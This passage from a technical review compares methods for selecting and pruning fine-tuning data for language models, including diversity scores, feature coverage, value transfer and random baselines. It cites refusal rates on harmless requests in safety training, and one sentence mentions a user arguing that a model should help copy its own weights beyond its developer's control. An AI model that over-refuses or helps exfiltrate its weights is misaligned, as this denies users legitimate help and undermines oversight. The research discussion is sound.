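In the privacy pool, the two properties could be "emergency" and "not an emergency". A set of twenty demonstrations with no emergencies has an infinite departure, so the formula prevents rare cases from being left out entirely. But it favours a set with one emergency, whose departure is 0.06, over a set with ten, whose departure is 0.72, although ten would show the exception far more clearly.

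The two aims can also be scored separately. In work on images, *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) measures how well a selection covers common visual factors and how many rare ones it contains.

Contrast between demonstrations shows the model which feature matters, as when two requests differ only in whether safety is at stake and get opposite responses. But if every such pair consists of polite English messages sent at night, nothing in the set shows that the rule also holds for other kinds of messages.

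The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that training examples should vary in both relevant and irrelevant features, and uses fork recognition as an analogy. If a network trains on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four tines falls in a gap surrounded by familiar examples, which the essay compares to a lake on an island. A fork with two or six tines lies in a "bay", because it is familiar in most respects but outside the training range on one that matters. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below in strange light is far out to sea, because it is unfamiliar in several respects at once. More examples can fill the lakes, but the bays need edge cases, and someone has to decide the right answer for each one. Surface is an irrelevant feature, so putting patterns on some of the forks is meant to teach the network to ignore it.

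For an AI system, the relevant variation is in the type of decision. One of the essay's examples is how to respond to a user who argues convincingly that the model should help copy its own weights out of its developer's control. The irrelevant variation is in context, detail and length. The essay cites research in which varying the walls, lighting and furniture in a simulator helped a flying robot cope with real rooms, but says that little work has tested the idea directly on alignment.

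A designer can combine contrast with broad variation. With twenty privacy demonstrations, the designer could invent five very different settings and write one demonstration for each of the four combinations of consent and safety in every setting. The eight irrelevant features then stay fixed within a setting and change between settings.

### Three examples, two of them identical

Suppose a set has three demonstrations. Two are identical, and the remaining one has nothing in common with them. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, the table of similarities is

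K = [1, 1, 0; 1, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1].

The mean pairwise distance, with distance defined as one minus similarity, is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The log determinant of K is minus infinity, because two identical rows make the determinant zero. Adding the identity matrix to K first, as FisherSFT does, gives log 6 = 1.79.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that comes from ecology, where researchers turn the entropy of a population into an effective number of species. For n examples, let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. They are never negative and they sum to one, so they behave like shares of a population. The Vendi score is

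VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Here the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score is about 1.89. The set counts as slightly fewer than two distinct examples because it contains unequal numbers of the two kinds.

| Set of three | Mean distance | log det K | log det (I + K) | Vendi score | Distinct tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1 | 0 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Two identical | 0.67 | −∞ | 1.79 | 1.89 | 2 |
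| All identical | 0 | −∞ | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |

Without the identity matrix, the log determinant is the same for a set with one duplicate as for a set made up entirely of duplicates. It is therefore a poor measure of a finished set's diversity, though its regularised form works well for choosing the next example.

Mean distance has other weaknesses. It is higher when points cluster at the extremes, so four points on a line from −1 to 1 score 1.11 if they are evenly spaced but 1.33 if two sit at each end. It also ignores correlations between features, as Friedman and Dieng show. In the privacy example, let similarity be the share of matching answers on two features, consent and politeness. One set of four requests has two polite ones with consent and two rude ones without it, so the model cannot separate consent from politeness. Another set has all four combinations. The mean distance over all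 pairs, including each request paired with itself, is 0.5 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

The Vendi score can still be insensitive to rare cases. A set of 99 identical refusals and one completely dissimilar response to an emergency scores 1.06, while a set of identical refusals alone scores 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure with an adjustable order q, where q = 1 gives the original score. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and high orders to duplicates. The same set scores 1.72 at q = 0.1 and 1.01 at infinite order. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication. A developer who cares about exceptions should also report the score at a low order.

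A simpler method is to label each example with tags, tasks or clusters and count the distinct labels in the set. But the count stops rising once every label has appeared. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) notes that a well-known tag-based method cannot select as many as 5,000 examples, because by then no remaining example adds a new tag. Cluster counts also depend on how many clusters the developer chooses. More clusters make finer distinctions, but *Diversify and Conquer* (2024) warns that too many produce clusters of pure noise, each of which is then represented in the set.

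The Vendi score and the mean distance are calculated without reference to any pool, so a garbled message raises both. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) addresses part of the problem by combining the distances between examples with the density of the data around them. This measure correlated better with the performance of two fine-tuned models than earlier diversity measures did, though only on general instruction-following tests.

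As with selection methods, the feature map can matter more than the measure. On the ten-feature privacy map, with similarity defined as the share of matching answers, a contrasting pair that differs only in whether safety is at stake has a similarity of 0.9 and a Vendi score of 1.22. A second pair that differs in all eight irrelevant features, but agrees on consent and safety, has a similarity of 0.2 and a score of 1.96. Maximising diversity on this map would therefore favour the second pair, which shows nothing about the effect of safety. If similarity counts only consent and safety, the first pair scores 1.75 and the second scores 1.

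### Embeddings, task labels and gradients

For ordinary prompts, researchers have to find a feature space in which diversity predicts what a model learns. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) compared several such spaces in more than 300 training runs. They generated 1.5 million mathematics problems and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. They then drew subsets of varying diversity, trained a model on each, and averaged its relative performance on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task.

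Their own measure, G-Vendi, is the Vendi score of the examples' gradients. The gradients come from a small model with half a billion parameters, and a random projection shortens each one to 1,024 numbers. They reason that training on one example reduces the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. If nobody knows which cases will come up, examples whose gradients point in many directions are more likely to help.

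| Measure | Rank correlation, mathematics | Rank correlation, inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi (gradients) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi score of text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean distance between text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Text embeddings did reasonably well here, but a second experiment shows how they can fail. Jung and colleagues built one dataset from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. A persona changes the topic and wording of a problem more than the reasoning it needs. With 10,000 training examples from each, the dataset with more seed problems led to much better performance on unfamiliar tests (54.8 against 38.2). G-Vendi correctly rated that dataset as more diverse (63.2 against 51.9), but the Vendi score of the embeddings rated it as less diverse (22.0 against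 24.5). A developer could make the same mistake by asking a model to write an ordinary privacy refusal in the voices of a thousand different people.

Gradient diversity has drawbacks for teaching values. Measuring it requires the responses, so it cannot help to choose prompts. Like the log determinant, it treats opposite gradients as duplicates, so a refusal and its exception could be counted as one example. The smallest subsets in these experiments had 10,000 examples, and the tasks had correct answers.

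Diversity can also be measured with task labels instead of vectors. Arabelly and colleagues worked with FLAN V2, which has 1,691 labelled tasks, and with Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions in eight categories. On FLAN, giving each task a roughly equal share of the demonstrations changed the score on the MMLU knowledge test by between −0.03 and +0.78 points relative to random choice. On Dolly, the change was +0.3 points at one budget and −2.0 at another. On this evidence, balancing the tasks does little by itself to improve the score.

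Arabelly and colleagues got better results by choosing more examples from tasks on which the model was less confident, with a minimum of about five per task. With examples from FLAN, this beat random choice by 0.6 to 2.2 points on MMLU. On Dolly, a model trained on 3,000 examples chosen this way scored 39.7, compared with 33.3 for random choice and 35.3 for training on the whole pool. The method may partly be measuring answer length, because it defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of every token in the model's answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a confidence of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so tasks with long answers look uncertain even when the probability of each token is the same.

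A model does not always need separate examples for each label. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained models on one topic at a time to match the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. With one exception, training on any topic also improved the match on each of the others. Training on questions about COVID, for instance, considerably improved the match on questions about trust. The models may have learned something general about how survey answers spread over the options, and not much about opinions. Whatever they learned, counting topics would have overstated how many the training set needed.

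### What a coverage percentage counts

A sparse autoencoder offers a more detailed vocabulary. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activations by combining a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers describe each feature by the text that activates it most. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found features in a Llama model, including one that responds to questions about robbery, one that responds to requests for help with cheating in exams, and one that responds only to the word "According".

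Their measure, feature activation coverage, is

(relevant features that the training set activates) / (relevant features that a large reference collection activates).

The method uses GPT-4o mini to judge which features are relevant to the task, and counts a feature as covered if at least one example activates it above a set threshold. It then finds the relevant features that no example covers, has a model write examples meant to activate them, and keeps the examples that do.

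In detecting toxic requests, coverage correlated with accuracy at 0.95 across the datasets compared, while measures based on words, syntax and text embeddings correlated only weakly. This may be partly because datasets closer to the task tend to do well on both coverage and accuracy. In a more controlled test, Li, Wu and colleagues kept the number of synthetic examples at 200 and varied the share of missing features the examples covered from 30% to 100%. Performance rose at each step. Compared with the starting model, the full method raised the toxicity score from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100 and the accuracy of a model that judges responses from 62.9% to 76.2%. It also improved instruction following and two tests of how far researchers could steer a model's answers. Preliminary results on mathematics and programming were less encouraging, and the researchers suggest that features from a single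 layer may miss complex reasoning.

The theory behind this measure is the paper's error bound, which depends on how closely the proportions of features in the training set match those in the target task. But coverage records only whether each feature appears at all, so a set with one robbery question has the same coverage of that feature as a set with a thousand.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies a similar measure to safety training. The team took an autoencoder with about 65,000 features from one layer of Qwen3-8B and used a judge model to select the features relevant to safety. They then generated prompts aimed at these features, discarded any prompt that failed to activate its target, and paired the rest with refusals or helpful answers as appropriate. The resulting prompts activated 99.74% of the target features, which is unsurprising given this filter. The same number of random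 safety-related prompts did not activate a substantial share of the target features.

The team then fine-tuned the model on general instructions plus different safety data and tested it on harmful and harmless prompts.

| Safety demonstrations | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
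| 4,000 existing + 4,000 feature-targeted | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Behaviour improved on the combined measure, and 8,000 demonstrations came close to the result of 120,000. But the whole gain over random synthetic data came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. A developer worried mainly about misuse might prefer the set with lower coverage. *Qwen-Scope* describes coverage as a proxy that does not guarantee better behaviour.

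The 99.74% figure does not measure the diversity of the responses, because the calculation uses only the prompts. Swapping refusals and compliance throughout would leave it unchanged. The calculation also counts features one at a time. Suppose the privacy example has features for consent, no consent, danger and no danger. Two requests, one with both consent and danger and one with neither, would activate all four features and give 100% coverage, but neither would show an emergency without consent. In covering-array terms, this is coverage of strength 1, and the privacy rule needs at least strength 2.

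A developer can calculate coverage of prompt features before anyone writes a response, which is one practical advantage it has over gradient diversity. Coverage is useful for finding subjects that a draft set has missed.

### How training on one value changes others

The measures so far compare individual examples. A developer who wants to teach many values also needs to know how the values relate, since demonstrations of one may strengthen or weaken another. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these relationships among 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and being considerate towards third parties.

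They trained four base models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen. Each training run taught a single value, either by supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 generated demonstrations of the value or by direct preference optimisation on 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response fitted the value better. Only 49 of the 66 values had enough preference data for direct preference optimisation, so the comparisons use those 49 for training and all 66 for testing.

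The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the model's average score for following a value before training and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The transfer is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

If the score starts at 0.6, a rise to 0.8 counts as a transfer of 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

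Training on a value closed 26% to 42% of the gap for that value on average, depending on the model and method. It also had considerable side effects on other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on preferences, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average size of the effect on other values, in either direction, was 0.18. The pattern of transfer was fairly stable across the eight combinations of model and method, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 between their transfer tables.

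Liu and colleagues then asked which measure of similarity between two values would predict the transfer between them. The best measures used the language model's internal activations, and their rank correlation with the measured transfer reached 0.45. One of these, the persona vector, is the difference between the model's average activations on responses that support a value and on responses that oppose it. Comparing text embeddings of the values' descriptions, as earlier classifications of AI values have done, was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Embedding examples of responses that support or oppose each value worked much better, even with the same embedding model.

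Training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty, but a similarity measure gives the same value in both directions. This alone limits its correlation with the effects of training to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore about half the maximum, which is high enough to suggest which side effects to test for but too low to replace the tests.

The result weakens the case for spreading a budget over categories that people have drawn up from descriptions. Liu and colleagues instead grouped values by persona vectors, and these groups matched the measured patterns of transfer better than two existing classifications did (2.6 standard deviations above chance, compared with 0.9 and 1.6). One of their four groups combines values about careful reasoning with values about doing a task well.

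This may not apply to ordinary training, because the model generated the demonstrations under instructions to put the chosen value above everything else, including the user's requests. Developers normally want a model to balance its values, and transfer between balanced values might be different.

### Similar values and varied situations

Another experiment is directly relevant to whether to maximise diversity. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, using 2,000 preference pairs for each value. They chose sets ranging from those with very similar values to those with very dissimilar ones, as measured by the average similarity between the six values' persona vectors.

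They tested each model by inserting into the conversation a reply that went against its trained values, as if the model had written it, and then making a neutral request such as "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its values instead of continuing to go against them. After adjusting for how well each model followed its values to begin with, they found that models trained on sets of more similar values were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Two other definitions of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62. Similarity between the values' descriptions was again a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.12 that could easily be due to chance.

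The models trained on dissimilar values were easier to push away from their trained behaviour, which complicates the choice for a developer with a small budget. The earlier result on transfer seems to favour dissimilar values, because values with similar activations tend to strengthen each other, so demonstrating several of them is partly repetition.

The repetition may be the explanation. All the sets had 12,000 preference pairs, but in a set of similar values most of those pairs push the model in related directions, so each value in effect receives more training. If so, dissimilar values could become equally robust with more examples of each. Another possible explanation is that the most similar sets tended to come from one family of values that models maintain easily. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only one model and one training method.

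The finding is about the diversity of values, whereas the argument in *Broadening the training set for alignment* is about the diversity of situations in which a model applies them. The two are compatible, because a developer could teach a small group of related values through demonstrations that vary widely in setting, stakes and wording. Liu and colleagues did not vary the range of situations within a value, so their results are not evidence for or against that plan.

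Developers also cannot choose values just because they are similar. The privacy rule combines respect for confidentiality with protection from danger, and these require opposite actions in an emergency where there is no consent. Leaving out the emergencies would make the set more uniform and perhaps make the model's behaviour more robust, but that behaviour would include refusing to give an ambulance crew the address. When a set has to contain values that can conflict, it is sensible to devote more of the demonstrations to cases where they do.

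## What do data-pruning studies report?

Pruning experiments far outnumber experiments on choosing prompts, because researchers who start with finished demonstrations can try a dozen methods without paying anyone to write a response. Pruning research began with images, and most early methods scored each example by difficulty and kept either the hardest or the easiest.

### Hard and easy images

An image classifier's error often falls as a power of the number of training examples, N. If error is proportional to N^(−0.1), halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) showed in theory that pruning the data using a good enough ranking of examples could make error fall faster than a power law, perhaps even exponentially. In its experiments on three image collections, including ImageNet, error did fall faster than a power law.

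Keeping the hardest examples worked better when images were plentiful, and keeping the easiest worked better when images were scarce. Easy examples show a classifier roughly where the boundary between two classes lies, but further easy examples soon add little. Hard examples lie near the boundary and help refine it, but only once the classifier has located it roughly.

This advice could work badly for a small set of demonstrations that includes an exception. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 privacy requests without consent, ten of them emergencies, and a partly trained model gives "decline" a probability of 99% for every request. The loss on the correct response is 0.01 for an ordinary request and 4.6 for an emergency, so keeping the easiest half removes every emergency. Keeping the hardest examples retains the emergencies but also any mistakes. If the writers wrongly shared information in 20 ordinary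 cases, those demonstrations also have a loss of 4.6 and make up two-thirds of the hardest 30.

Difficulty scores also did badly on images when researchers kept only a small share of the pool. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) found that the leading methods did worse than random choice, and traced the failure to lost coverage. Its own method, which selects for coverage as well as importance, beat random choice by 7 percentage points and earlier methods by at least 19.6 when keeping a tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The earlier methods were therefore at least 12.5 points worse than random choice. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that score-based methods are unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

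### Random choice from very large pools

Researchers then built similar scores for language models, but usually tested them on small collections from a single source. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six of these methods on two larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat has about 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. Each method picked 10,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B. For comparison, the researchers drew five random sets of the same size from each pool. They averaged scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

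Six methods, two pools and two models give 24 comparisons, each against five random sets. A method no different from random choice has a one in six chance of beating all five random sets and the same chance of doing worse than all five, so chance alone would produce about four of each result. The selected sets beat all five random sets in five comparisons and did worse than all five in ten.

Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random choice (no p-value was below 0.30). This is weak evidence, because the test seems to pool scores from tasks whose typical levels run from about 35 to over 80, and that spread would hide a steady gain of a point or two. ZIP, which favours text that compresses poorly, may have had a real advantage on WildChat, where it beat every random set with both models, though by less than a point.

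Spreading the selection over the pool improved the results of the worst-performing score, but only to within the range of the random sets. Choosing the examples with the highest cross-entropy gave averages of 47.6 on Llama 3 and 54.0 on Qwen2. Sorting OpenHermes into clusters first and applying the score within each cluster raised the averages to 52.5 and 57.2.

*Chasing Random* (2024) similarly concludes that selection strategies are not reliably competitive and may do worse than random sampling when the dataset, budget or benchmark changes. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. Their pool contained 5.8 million examples collected for Tülu 2, an openly published training mixture. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven tests. Each method chose a separate set for each test in the first two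 columns below, and one set for all seven in the last.

| Method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run | Not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity is high when the model assigns a response low probability. IFD, or instruction-following difficulty, compares the model's loss on a response given its prompt with its loss on the response alone, so a high value means the prompt does little to help the model predict the response. Selecting by either score worked less well with the larger pool, perhaps because that pool contains more extreme examples.

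RDS+ improved with the larger pool, but unlike random choice, it uses tens to hundreds of examples that resemble the test. It represents each example by a weighted average of the model's hidden states, then goes through the test-like examples in turn, adding the pool example most similar to each. Its success is therefore better evidence for choosing examples to suit stated targets, as SIFT does, than for any general measure of a good example.

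Ivison and colleagues got inconsistent results when they replaced the test-like examples with Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user prompts. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average score barely changed, at 50.4. When they chose 939,000 examples from the newer Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena Hard targets gave 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice and 76.1 for test-like targets.

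### Difficulty against coverage

Pandia and colleagues tested directly whether coverage explains the strength of random choice. They adapted five difficulty scores to fine-tuning.

| Score | What it measures | Hard examples have |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the response is to the model | High values |
| Confidence | Average probability per token of the correct response, over the epochs of training | Low values |
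| Variability | Standard deviation of that probability over the epochs | High values |
| Variance of gradients | How much the output's sensitivity to the input changes during training | High values |
| Pointwise usable information | How much more probable the response is to a model trained with the prompts than to one trained without them | Low values |

By the usual estimate, training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it. With three epochs (passes through the training data), the confidence, variability and gradient scores therefore take nine times as much computation as perplexity, and pointwise usable information takes eighteen times as much.

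The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the multiple-choice question sets Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. Pandia and colleagues chose these sets because fine-tuning on them raises accuracy by at least ten points, which is enough for differences between selection methods to show. Each method kept between 1% and 75% of the examples. With most methods, accuracy levelled off by 50%, so the sets contain a lot of redundancy. For both models, the best difficulty score was variability on Social IQa and variance of gradients on the other two sets, but random choice was competitive throughout and often did best.

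To measure coverage, the researchers clustered the examples by the model's last hidden state. Let Pⱼ be the share of the pool in cluster j, Qⱼ the share of the subset in that cluster, and Mⱼ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ/Mⱼ),

which is zero when the subset has exactly the pool's proportions. For Llama 3, the rank correlations between divergence and accuracy were −0.71 on CommonsenseQA, −0.81 on Social IQa and −0.87 on CosmosQA. For OLMo 2 they were −0.83, −0.90 and −0.88.

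These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage. Pandia and colleagues computed each one across budgets as well as methods. A larger subset resembles the pool more closely and also improves the model more, so some correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect at a given budget.

Their second test selected for coverage alone. The method forms one cluster for each example in the budget and draws one example at random from each cluster. On the three question sets, it roughly matched random choice and only occasionally beat it. This is the result to expect under the coverage explanation if a random draw already covers a uniform pool well. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster did not improve results, and it made them worse at small budgets.

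Deliberate coverage should have more of an advantage when the pool is mixed. The researchers took 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, trained OLMo 2 on subsets of them, and tested it on MMLU (knowledge), BBH (reasoning) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Examples | MMLU, random | MMLU, coverage | BBH, random | BBH, coverage | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
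| 2,500 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 5,000 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 7,500 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 12,500 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Training on all 50,000 examples scored 62.2, 48.5 and 45.9. With 5% of the data (2,500 examples), coverage beat the full pool on MMLU, but on HumanEval it trailed a random 5% by 4.7 points and the full pool by 14.1. The HumanEval scores are noisy. Random choice lost 5.4 points when its budget doubled from 2,500 to 5,000 examples, and the extra data is unlikely to have caused that. Neither coverage's deficit at 2,500 nor its later leads of about three points show which method is better for programming. Its advantage on MMLU is more consistent, but it is about a point.

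At 500 examples, a bad selection criterion lowered the BBH score far more than the best one raised it. Selecting for high variability cut the score to 7.5 and selecting for high perplexity cut it to 11.5, while selecting for coverage raised it 1.2 points above random choice. A developer with a very small budget therefore has more reason to avoid a bad criterion than to search for the best one.

### Methods that beat random choice

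Two studies from 2026 report steady gains over random choice. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts at three levels of detail, so that an example about a narrow topic also counts towards the broader topics above it. For each concept, they add up how strongly the chosen examples express it, weighting each example by a quality score. They raise this total to the power 0.85, so that further examples of a well-represented concept add less. They also set quotas for examples of different lengths, because their quality score favours short ones.

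They selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 mixture. The overall score below gives equal weight to six tests with checkable answers and three in which another model judges the responses.

| Model | Overall, random | Overall, H-MSAE | Overall, all data | Checkable tests, random | Checkable tests, H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.33 | 46.31 | 44.68 | 61.52 | 63.19 |
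| Qwen3-4B | 55.54 | 58.18 | 57.15 | 76.35 | 77.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.33 | 61.61 | 56.51 | 75.75 | 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.31 | 51.83 | 53.59 | 64.56 | 63.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.13 | 51.28 | 49.91 | 61.14 | 60.66 |

H-MSAE beat random choice overall on every model, and beat training on all the data on every model except Llama. But random choice did better on the checkable tests with Llama and Mistral, and on Llama its average on those tests was the highest of all nine selections of 50,000. The large gain on Qwen3-8B partly reflects one odd result. The model trained on the random set scored 66.7 on MMLU, while those trained on the eight other selections scored between 77.5 and 78.3. If the random-set model had scored 78, H-MSAE's overall lead over random choice would have been about 3.3 points instead of 4.3.

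A better-controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B used three training runs and gave every method the same length quotas. H-MSAE scored 58.86, selection by quality score alone scored 58.14, and random selection scored 56.64. The quality score can therefore account for about two-thirds of H-MSAE's 2.2-point gain over random selection, and coverage adds the rest. Someone choosing prompts cannot obtain the part of the gain that comes from the quality score.

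The other method is the cluster-based one from *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*. For each instruction, it samples five of the model's own answers and scores how far apart they are and whether they differ in several directions. With budgets of 10,000 examples and results averaged over five training runs, it beat random choice on all three pools tested, by 3.7 to 6.5 points with Llama 3 8B and by 2.3 to 2.9 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

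The method depends heavily on its settings. On one pool with Llama 3, it scored 50.85 with 1,000 clusters, against 46.06 for random choice. With 200, 500 or 2,000 clusters it scored between 45.2 and 46.2, so the advantage disappeared. With only one of the two parts of its selection score, it fell below 44. The gains on the other pools make it unlikely that the result came only from lucky tuning, but a developer with a new pool would not know the right number of clusters in advance. One advantage for choosing prompts is that the selection score needs only the model's answers, not an expert's.

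### Why the results conflict

IFD shows how far the verdict on a single method can vary.

| Study | Examples chosen | Model | Random | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 10,000 of about 1 million | Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 48.7 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 326,000 of 5.8 million | Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* | 10,000 of 52,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.1 | 48.9 |
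| Cui and colleagues | 50,000 of 939,000 | Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 56.6 |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers, against 43.2 for balanced random choice. But on SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, IFD scored 17.0 and balanced random choice scored 87.9. A study that relied on judged conversation would have recommended the IFD selection, which this study rejects. None of the other three studies in the table includes a test like SQuAD.

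Scores on a knowledge test such as MMLU can also be misleading. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on all of OpenHermes lowered Qwen2's MMLU score from 70.2 to 68.5 and Llama 3's from 65.3 to 63.9. When fine-tuning on the full dataset lowers the score, a selected subset may do well because it harms the model less rather than because it teaches more.

Filtering can help only if the pool contains examples worth removing. On a pool of 100,000 worked-reasoning examples, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* reports that a Llama 3 model scored 40.2 when trained on the whole pool, 45.1 when trained on the 10,000 examples selected by the paper's own method, and 44.3 with IFD. With the same model on WizardLM, a pool of harder instructions, five of the seven rival methods did worse than random selection.

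Response length confounds many comparisons. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. When GPT-4 compared the resulting model with one trained on 1,000 random examples, the long-response model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 46 percentage points. A model trained on 1,000 varied instructions chosen by clustering did worse than the random-choice model, with a loss rate 11 points above its win rate. GPT-4 may be biased towards long answers, but the long-response model also led on tests that don't call for them, averaging 49.9 against 47.9.

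Xia and colleagues picked examples by length within clusters. With Llama 3, the results beat those from all five random sets on both pools, but with Qwen2 they stayed within the random range. When response lengths differ, fixing the number of examples also does not fix the budget, because a thousand long responses contain more text to train on than a thousand short ones and take an expert longer to write.

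Some headline results compare a selected set only with the full pool, which can't show how much of any gain comes from the selection. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, report that a Llama 2 model trained on 520 selected Alpaca examples averaged 56.2 on four tests, against 55.3 when trained on all 52,000. But in Shen's tests, a random subset of Alpaca also beat the full set, by 47.9 to 46.2. Jiang and colleagues did test random subsets, but in a separate experiment with the older LLaMA-7B. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that training on 5% or less of a pool of two million examples beat training on the whole pool by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

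*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) has the same problem, because its main results include no random baseline. Its method selects examples that make related tasks easier for the model when placed in its prompt. A medical experiment in the paper does include a random baseline, and the method won all six comparisons. The paper also gives evidence against selecting examples by difficulty. In its two datasets, 10% and 14% of the hardest tenth of examples were also in the most helpful tenth, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

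Few studies repeat their runs often enough to detect small gains. The five random sets that Xia and colleagues drew from OpenHermes produced scores that differed by 2.2 points on Qwen2 and 2.4 on Llama 3. A method that beats a single random set by two points may therefore have been compared with an unusually weak one. Ivison and colleagues repeated their random baselines three times but ran each selection method once, as many studies do to save computation.

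Counting the computation spent on selection can also reverse a ranking. RDS+ must read the whole pool, and reading 5.8 million examples takes about as much computation as training on 970,000 of them for two epochs, if their lengths are similar. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth this computation only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. Below that size, training on a larger random set would be a better use of the same computation. Xia and colleagues report that ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples. The computation used for selection matters much less when experts write the responses, because their time is then the main expense and a larger random set would take more of it.

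Studies that seem to test the same idea often change several things at once. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares three papers on choosing examples for a stated target and finds that they differ in data representation, similarity measure, selection algorithm, pool and budget. When one of them reports a better result, readers cannot tell which difference produced it.

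### Rare groups

Pruning can remove almost all of a small group of examples without much effect on the usual measures. Suppose 1% of the privacy requests in a pool are emergencies, in which safety is at stake, and the clusters separate them from the ordinary requests. Pandia and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure coverage, meaning how closely a subset keeps the pool's proportions. A subset with no emergencies has a divergence of only 0.003 (with natural logarithms), while a subset with equal numbers of emergencies and ordinary requests has a divergence of 0.19. By this measure, the subset with no emergencies has far better coverage.

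An average test score can also hide the damage. MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects, so a 20-point fall in one subject lowers the average by only 0.35 points.

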